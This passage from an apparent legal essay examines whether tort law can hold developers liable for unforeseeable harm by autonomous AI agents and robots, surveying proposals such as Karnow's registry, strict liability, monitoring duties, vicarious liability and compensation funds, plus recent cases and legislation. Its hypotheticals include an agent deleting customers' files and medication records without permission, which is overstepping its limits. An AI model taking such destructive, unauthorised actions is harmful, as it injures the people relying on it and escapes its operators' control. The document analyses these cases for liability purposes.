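Herbosch limits his argument to existing and foreseeable systems, which he classes as "weak" AI. He accepts that a future "strong" AI, with the general abilities of a person, might make even the category of harm unpredictable, and he notes that the line between the two will blur as agents take on more kinds of work. Abungu describes commercial agents that already operate websites and desktop programs. An agent that can do much of what a person does at a computer can also cause much of the same harm. One could list those harms in advance,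 but the longer the list, the closer it comes to the general claim that computers hurt people. Karnow's argument is therefore stronger for agents of this kind than for a tool that reads scans.

Even some writers who doubt that existing law can cope keep most of its concepts. *Acting with AI* (2026), for example, describes liability frameworks as "breaking down" for agents, yet it analyses the problem through control, authorisation, reliance and foreseeability, all of which it calls familiar to tort law.

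### Unpredictability as a design choice

Abungu argues that these machines are unpredictable because developers make them so. Developers could build simpler models, such as decision trees, whose steps a person can follow, but they usually prefer large neural networks because these are more accurate and can do more. They also choose to let a model work out its own way to a goal.

He calls these decisions abstraction choices, using an idea from the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and colleagues. An engineer who defines a coffee machine as something that turns water and beans into coffee has decided to leave the source of the water to others. A developer who asks only for accuracy has decided not to require a model that people can understand. Abungu thinks it would be unjust to let the developer then use the resulting unpredictability as a defence. The designers of Calo's car, who let its software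 experiment, are a good example of developers making such a choice.

Developers could answer that the whole industry builds models this way, but Abungu replies that courts have often found an industry's customs careless. Developers could also point to their spending on research into how models work, which he regards as a late attempt to repair a problem they created. A more serious difficulty for Abungu is his concession that simpler models cannot easily do some of what complex ones do. If no transparent model could run a hospital's schedule or write software, the developer had to choose between an opaque agent and no agent, and building the opaque one may be reasonable. In that case, Abungu's argument gives a reason to make developers pay for the risks they profit from, but it does not show that they were careless.

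His proposal for negligence law has three parts:

1. Courts should keep the present rules where these already favour injured people. In Oregon, for example, courts in effect presume that harm was foreseeable when they decide whether the defendant owed a duty of care.
2. Where judges decide duty by examining the particular facts, as in New York, they should use a general category instead. A developer would owe a duty in respect of any personal injury that results from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of its autonomous agent, misalignment meaning behaviour that conflicts with human intentions or values. States such as Iowa and Nebraska, which presume a duty but allow exceptions on grounds of policy, should reserve those exceptions for extraordinary cases, such as threats to national security.
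3. Juries should continue to decide breach and proximate cause on the facts of each case.

The proposal covers only personal injury claims against the developers of highly autonomous agents. In Abungu's example, an agent that schedules operations at a hospital wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. In a state with a fact-specific test, the developer might persuade a judge to dismiss the claim because nobody could have predicted this particular scheduling error. Under the proposal, the claim would go forward.

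Abungu wants the developer to remain free to argue to the jury that the death was unforeseeable, so his reform would give victims a better chance of a hearing without guaranteeing that they win. He also admits that some claims would fail under the present rules before reaching a jury, which is a substantial concession to Karnow.

Tort scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object to duties that ignore foreseeability, because people cannot take precautions against what they cannot foresee. Abungu answers that his proposal keeps foreseeability at the later stages, and that a wider duty could still encourage general precautions, such as making models more transparent.

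### Few direct replies to Karnow

These writers mostly address Karnow's reasoning without responding to him directly. Abungu does not cite him but disputes similar arguments by others, including Calo, Kowert and the lawyer Yavar Bathaee. Herbosch cites Karnow's 1996 article on the appeal of autonomous systems but does not address his argument about foreseeability. Casey's list of leading contributors to the debate includes Hubbard and Calo but not Karnow, and Calo discusses foreseeability without mentioning Karnow. Hubbard first presented his paper at We Robot in 2012, a year before Karnow presented his, so it did not begin as a reply.

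### Two court cases

Courts have so far dealt with easier cases than the car in the garage. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to a chatbot on the Character.AI app. On 21 May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed much of the case to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She also accepted, at this early stage, that releasing the app to the public could create a foreseeable risk of harm.

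The mother did not have to show that anyone could have predicted the chatbot's particular words, so the ruling fits the broad view of foreseeability. But the judge had to assume the allegations were true, and the law firm Jones Walker notes that her order did not resolve the merits. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the order remains an early ruling by one trial judge that other courts are free to reject.

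*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. His car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. On 1 August 2025 a jury found that Autopilot was defectively designed and that Tesla had failed to warn adequately. It put a third of the blame on Tesla and the rest on the driver. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside.

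The verdict shows that a company whose software was steering can be liable even when the driver was careless. It offers little evidence about how tort law would handle Karnow's robots, because Autopilot required human supervision and a distracted driver hitting a parked car is among the most predictable accidents on the road.

### Published incidents as warnings

In 2026, AI developers published accounts of their own agents misbehaving. In a negligence case, such an account could be useful evidence of what a company knew or should have known. The company that published it can hardly deny knowing about the misbehavior, and a plaintiff could argue that its competitors should have read the account.

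Suppose a developer reports that its agent deleted a customer's files while tidying a server. A year later, a similar agent deletes a hospital's medication records, and a patient receives the wrong drug. American courts generally admit earlier accidents as evidence of a known danger only if they are similar enough to the one in dispute, so the lawyers would again argue over how to describe the danger. The patient's lawyer would say that agents were known to delete data without permission, and the developer would reply that no agent had ever deleted a medical record. The patient's description seems better, since the same precautions, such as backups and limits on what the agent may delete, would have prevented both accidents. The hospital might also share the blame, because it could have read the report before relying on the agent.

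This is close to Karnow's suggestion that experience with robots could bring them back within ordinary tort law, though a report does little to help someone harmed in an entirely new way.

A large collection of reports might do more, because it could show how often agents cause serious harm of any kind. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents have caused 20 serious accidents in ten million tasks, with an average loss of $1 million. The expected loss is $2 a task. If monitoring costs 50 cents a task and would prevent half of that loss, the Hand formula requires it, even though nobody can predict what the next accident will be. That would help a victim prove carelessness. The victim would still have to prove proximate cause, and the developer could object that figures from older agents don't reliably predict how a new one will perform.

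## Proposals to change the liability rules, and what they owe to Karnow

Published reports of a new kind of accident come too late to help its first victim, and several writers have proposed ways to pay that person. Karnow's *Liability for Distributed Artificial Intelligences* (1996), written long before the chapter, proposed bypassing the courts with a scheme that resembles insurance. He had presented a summary the year before at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas.

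### Karnow's registry

The 1996 article is about programs that work together across a network. Its main example is Alef, an imaginary air traffic control system made up of many small programs running on aircraft, at airports and in control towers. Aircraft makers, pilots, human controllers and Alef itself write these programs, which join and leave the system all the time. Alef might detect that collision alarms sound long before a collision is near, and begin routing aircraft closer to obstacles. Or it might run short of memory and drop contact with a plane at the critical moment.

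Karnow saw two obstacles to a claim after a crash. First, he argued that courts should treat Alef's bad decisions as superseding causes, like unexpected fog, because they are unforeseeable. He later applied the same argument to robots. Second, even if the harm were foreseeable, a court would have to choose which contributing causes deserve legal blame to find a proximate cause. Alef's programs act at the same time, alter one another and disappear, so an error is "caused by all and none" of them.

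Karnow's example from real computers is less persuasive. In 1995 a disk controller corrupted data under a new IBM operating system, and he argues that no reasonable person would have predicted it. But somebody knew enough to see the danger. According to a report he quotes in a footnote, the flaw came to light in 1994, and a software patch had corrected it until the new system disabled the patch.

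Suing the programs themselves would not help. Karnow had sketched a form of legal personality for software in 1994, but he concedes that it does not solve this problem, since a court would still have to decide which program was to blame. He proposed a "Turing Registry" instead, borrowing the name from William Gibson's novel *Neuromancer*. It would work as follows:

1. A developer submits a program, and the registry examines which decisions it can make alone, how it responds to remote instructions and which other systems it might affect.
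2. The registry charges a premium that rises with the program's intelligence, because Karnow expects more adaptable programs to be riskier. A program that could reach a power grid would cost far more to register than one that books trips.
3. The registry adds an encrypted certificate. Airlines, hotels and other businesses admit only certified programs, which gives developers a commercial reason to join.
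4. If a certified program is a factual cause of harm, the registry pays. Nobody has to prove fault or proximate cause.

Suppose a travel program books five floors of a hotel over Christmas as a precaution. To be paid, the hotel would need to show only that the program was involved. Ordinary liability insurance, by contrast, would pay only if the developer were liable. Policies that cover a business's own losses usually exclude some risks, and the parties may then argue about whether an excluded risk was the proximate cause.

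One objection is that almost anything in a network can be a factual cause of almost anything else, so the registry could face claims for remote losses. If Alef causes a crash, for example, shareholders in the company that made the radar might seek compensation. Karnow answers that the registry's contracts could cover only immediate damage or cap each payment. This would limit liability much as proximate cause does, but everyone would know the limit in advance.

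Karnow admits other limits. If Alef takes electricity from nearby homes, the residents may fall outside the scheme and have to sue. The registry would also have to estimate how often a program will misbehave in the long run, and he leaves open whether anyone can do that. Programs that keep rewriting themselves might also become unrecognisable, so he proposes certifying the messages they send, which would let other computers reject any message without a valid tag.

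Karnow changed his mind about one alternative. In 1996 he thought attempts to give programs a store of common sense were "probably doomed", but his later chapter suggests common sense as a way to make robots predictable enough for tort law.

### Strict liability without fault

Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, would keep these cases in court but stop asking who was at fault. He gives the example of a pedestrian who darts in front of a driverless car. The car's designers have instructed it to avoid hitting people no matter what, and it could steer into a wall without unreasonable risk to its passengers. Instead it brakes gently and hits her. She has no manufacturing defect claim, because the car's mechanical parts worked perfectly. A design claim would be expensive and might fail, since jurors could find the car's choice sensible.

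Vladeck proposes strict liability "completely uncoupled from notions of fault" for accidents that nobody can reasonably trace to human error. The court would treat the accident as proof of a defect, even if there was strong evidence against one. He thinks this is fairer to blameless victims, and that companies can absorb the cost or spread it through their prices. It would also save money on lawyers and experts, and make companies' costs more predictable. The companies that designed, programmed and built the car would share the liability as a common enterprise. Otherwise the carmaker would probably pay alone, even when another firm's software was the likely cause. He also considers making the car a legal person and requiring it to carry insurance.

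The pedestrian's accident is hard to explain, but the harm is foreseeable, because everyone knows that cars hit people. In Calo's example, a household is poisoned because its car has learned to run its engine in the garage at night. That household could recover only if the court dropped foreseeability from proximate cause as well as from the test for a defect.

Rachum-Twaig objects that strict liability makes sense when one party is best placed to weigh a risk against the cost of avoiding it, but the maker of an unpredictable robot may know no more about the risk than anyone else. The economist Steven Shavell argues that strict liability gives companies a reason to find out, but Rachum-Twaig replies that this may be technically impossible. Vladeck's argument about spreading the cost still holds, since a company can raise its prices without knowing what its next accident will be. But the same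 argument could justify making any large company pay for any accident. The better reason to hold makers liable is that they profit from putting an unpredictable machine among other people.

### Duties to monitor, stop and repair

Rachum-Twaig also rejects the assumption that someone must always compensate an innocent victim. He would keep negligence but add three duties for those who design or operate robots:

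- **Monitoring.** They should watch for unusual behaviour and warn people who may be in danger.
- **Emergency brakes.** They should build in a way to shut the robot down or switch off its intelligence.
- **Support and patching.** They should use what they learn from monitoring to repair or recall robots already in use.

A court would presume negligence if the responsible party had neglected one of these duties. If that party had complied, the victim would have to prove negligence in the ordinary way and could not rely on product liability. The duties would fall on whoever was best able to carry them out, which might be the manufacturer, a company running the robot as a service or, in some cases, the user.

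These rules let a court decide from records instead of asking what the maker could have predicted. The maker of the car in the garage could not have listed everything the car's software might learn, but it could have noticed that engines were starting at two in the morning. If the maker had no monitoring, the family would probably win. If it had a good system and the deaths occurred on the first night, before anyone could react, the family would be no better off than under current law and would also have lost its product claim.

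The proposal's main weakness as an answer to Karnow is that it helps least when the harm is sudden and new. Rachum-Twaig can reply that the duties would prevent some accidents, and that monitoring records would make carelessness easier to prove in others. He also accepts that some victims will bear their own losses under any sensible theory of tort.

### Treating the machine like an employee

Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, asks courts to judge what the machine did instead of what its designers foresaw. If a reasonable person in the machine's place would have acted differently, whoever deployed it would pay, much as an employer pays for an employee's wrong.

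Huberman borrows an example from the legal scholar Ryan Abbott. Negligence law applies when a crane operator misjudges the drop point and lowers a steel frame onto a passer-by, and product liability applies when the crane tips over because of a defect. If a computer operates the crane and makes the same mistake as the human operator, current law still groups the accident with the defective crane. Abbott and Huberman argue that the computer has taken over a person's job, so courts should judge its work as they would a person's.

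Vicarious liability suits Karnow's problem because it does not require the employer to have foreseen the particular wrong. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunken Coast Guard seaman turned some wheels on a drydock wall for no apparent reason, and his ship fell against the dock and damaged it. The government had to pay because such damage was a characteristic risk of employing seamen who regularly crossed the dock, often after drinking. Huberman would similarly hold deployers responsible for the characteristic risks of a machine that chooses its own methods.

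Under the proposal, the family in the garage example would have a strong case. A reasonable person would not leave an engine running all night beneath a sleeping household, so the car's conduct would be wrongful whether or not its designers had thought of carbon monoxide. But the proposal still depends on foreseeability. If a robot's harmless-looking hum made the mink on a nearby farm eat their young, a reasonable person would not have foreseen the harm, and the farmer would get nothing. Comparing a machine to a reasonable person also becomes difficult when the machine uses a method no human could have used.

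Huberman classes machines as legal agents without legal personhood, so their acts can make the deployer liable but nobody can sue the machine. Critics can object that a machine is a tool and cannot commit a wrong. Huberman replies that he is using a legal metaphor to settle what people owe one another, and that it does not depend on whether machines have minds. Rachum-Twaig had raised a more practical problem the year before. American law defines an employee partly by the employer's right to control how the work is done, and an unpredictable robot may not be under that kind of control. Huberman's best answer is that the machine acts only for its deployer's purposes. That is a good moral reason for making the deployer pay, but courts would have to extend the present rule.

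### A fund, and a change to the Hand formula

Erdélyi and Erdélyi return to something like Karnow's first idea. They propose guarantee schemes modelled on the funds that repay depositors when a bank fails. AI companies would have to contribute in advance, with riskier companies paying more, and a separate agency would run the scheme for each field, such as medicine or transport. A victim could claim when the harm was unforeseeable or a lawsuit would be too complicated, so the family in the garage would qualify without showing that anyone had been careless. Victims who accepted payment would give up the right to sue.

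Such a fund can make companies less careful, because it pays for their accidents. Requiring riskier companies to contribute more is meant to prevent this, but the amounts are hard to set. Rachum-Twaig thinks the unpredictability of robots would make it almost impossible to calculate premiums for no-fault insurance. He adds that such a scheme would need many countries to agree, since a robot's maker, operator and user may each be in a different country.

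The objection about premiums is too strong. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 household robots cause ten serious accidents a year, each costing $500,000. The fund needs $5 million a year, or $50 a robot, and nobody has to predict what the accidents will be. Setting a premium is hardest for a new type of robot with no accident record. Collecting the money after an accident would avoid the need for a forecast. Erdélyi and Erdélyi discuss this option but prefer payment in advance, partly because the money is then more certain to be there when a victim claims.

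Where harm is foreseeable, they would keep the courts but change the Hand formula, under which it is negligent to leave out a precaution that costs less than the expected loss. They add a term *U* for the economic and social usefulness of AI, so that a company is negligent only if

*P* × *L* > *B* + *U*.

This makes negligence harder to prove. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 a machine and the expected loss without it is $6. Leaving it out is negligent under the ordinary formula. If a court sets *U* at $5, the right-hand side becomes $7, which is more than the expected loss, and the company is not liable.

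Erdélyi and Erdélyi defend the change by pointing out that courts in some other common law countries already consider the usefulness of an activity. That is a good reason to count any benefit that a precaution would destroy, but it does little to justify excusing a company that could have added a $2 safeguard and kept the whole benefit. The change could also leave some victims without compensation, because a victim who loses because of *U* has suffered a foreseeable harm and so might not qualify for the fund either.

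### Who cites the chapter

Later writers use Karnow's chapter mainly to describe the problem and take their remedies from elsewhere. Huberman cites it in four footnotes, to show that scholars fear a liability gap and to support his account of machines that choose their own methods. He also cites it for the claims that their unforeseeable behaviour makes it hard to find anyone at fault and that victims will therefore bear the cost. Sheriff draws on the chapter's definition and spectrum of autonomy.

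Erdélyi and Erdélyi make the most use of Karnow's paper. They summarise its argument as part of the case for their fund, and also cite it for general points about tort law, such as that duties of care are limited to foreseeable harm. They say that other commentators confirm Karnow's view of foreseeability. One of these appears to be Woodrow Barfield, who was the commentator on Karnow's paper at We Robot, so his agreement may not be independent.

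Other writers reached similar conclusions from different sources. Vladeck published his essay two years before Karnow's chapter appeared in *Robot Law*, and he says he draws significantly on a book by the Italian legal theorist Ugo Pagallo. Rachum-Twaig makes nearly the same argument about foreseeability as Karnow, but relies on Calo and an article by Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey instead of citing him. Abungu and Herbosch, writing more recently, do not cite the chapter either.

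In 2017 the European Parliament recommended compulsory insurance for some robots, a compensation fund and a register linking each robot to its fund. These proposals closely resemble Karnow's registry scheme, but that does not show that the Parliament took the idea from him.

### What legislation changes

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm from arguing as a defence that the AI did so autonomously. The victim must still prove every element of the claim, and the statute expressly allows defendants to present evidence about causation and foreseeability and to blame other people. The carmaker in Calo's example could not argue that the car had acted on its own, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the poisoning. AB 316 may therefore defeat Karnow's 1996 suggestion that a program's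 own decision is a superseding cause, but it does not affect the argument of his chapter.

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product, so a defendant can no longer argue that a program is not a product because it is intangible. The victim must prove a defect, the damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

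The directive makes the defect and the causal link easier to prove. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if it refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it unless the company rebuts the presumption. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must also consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale.

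One of the directive's defences leaves Karnow's problem partly in place. A manufacturer can generally escape liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge at the relevant time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may exclude this defence in some circumstances. The defence would probably fail in the garage case, since the danger of exhaust fumes is well known, but it might succeed for a new hazard. The directive also covers only certain losses, chiefly injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, so someone whose software agent made a ruinous investment would have to rely on other law.

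The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped victims bring claims based on fault. In some cases courts could have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused an AI's harmful output, and ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The victim would generally still have had to prove the fault. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so national rules continue to govern those claims.

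In the United States, the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and leave stronger state laws in place. If that means liability without fault, a victim would no longer have to prove carelessness but would still have to show that the model caused the harm. For the family in the garage, the most important questions would be whether the bill's wording counts people who bought the car as third parties and whether it makes developers pay for consequences that nobody could foresee.
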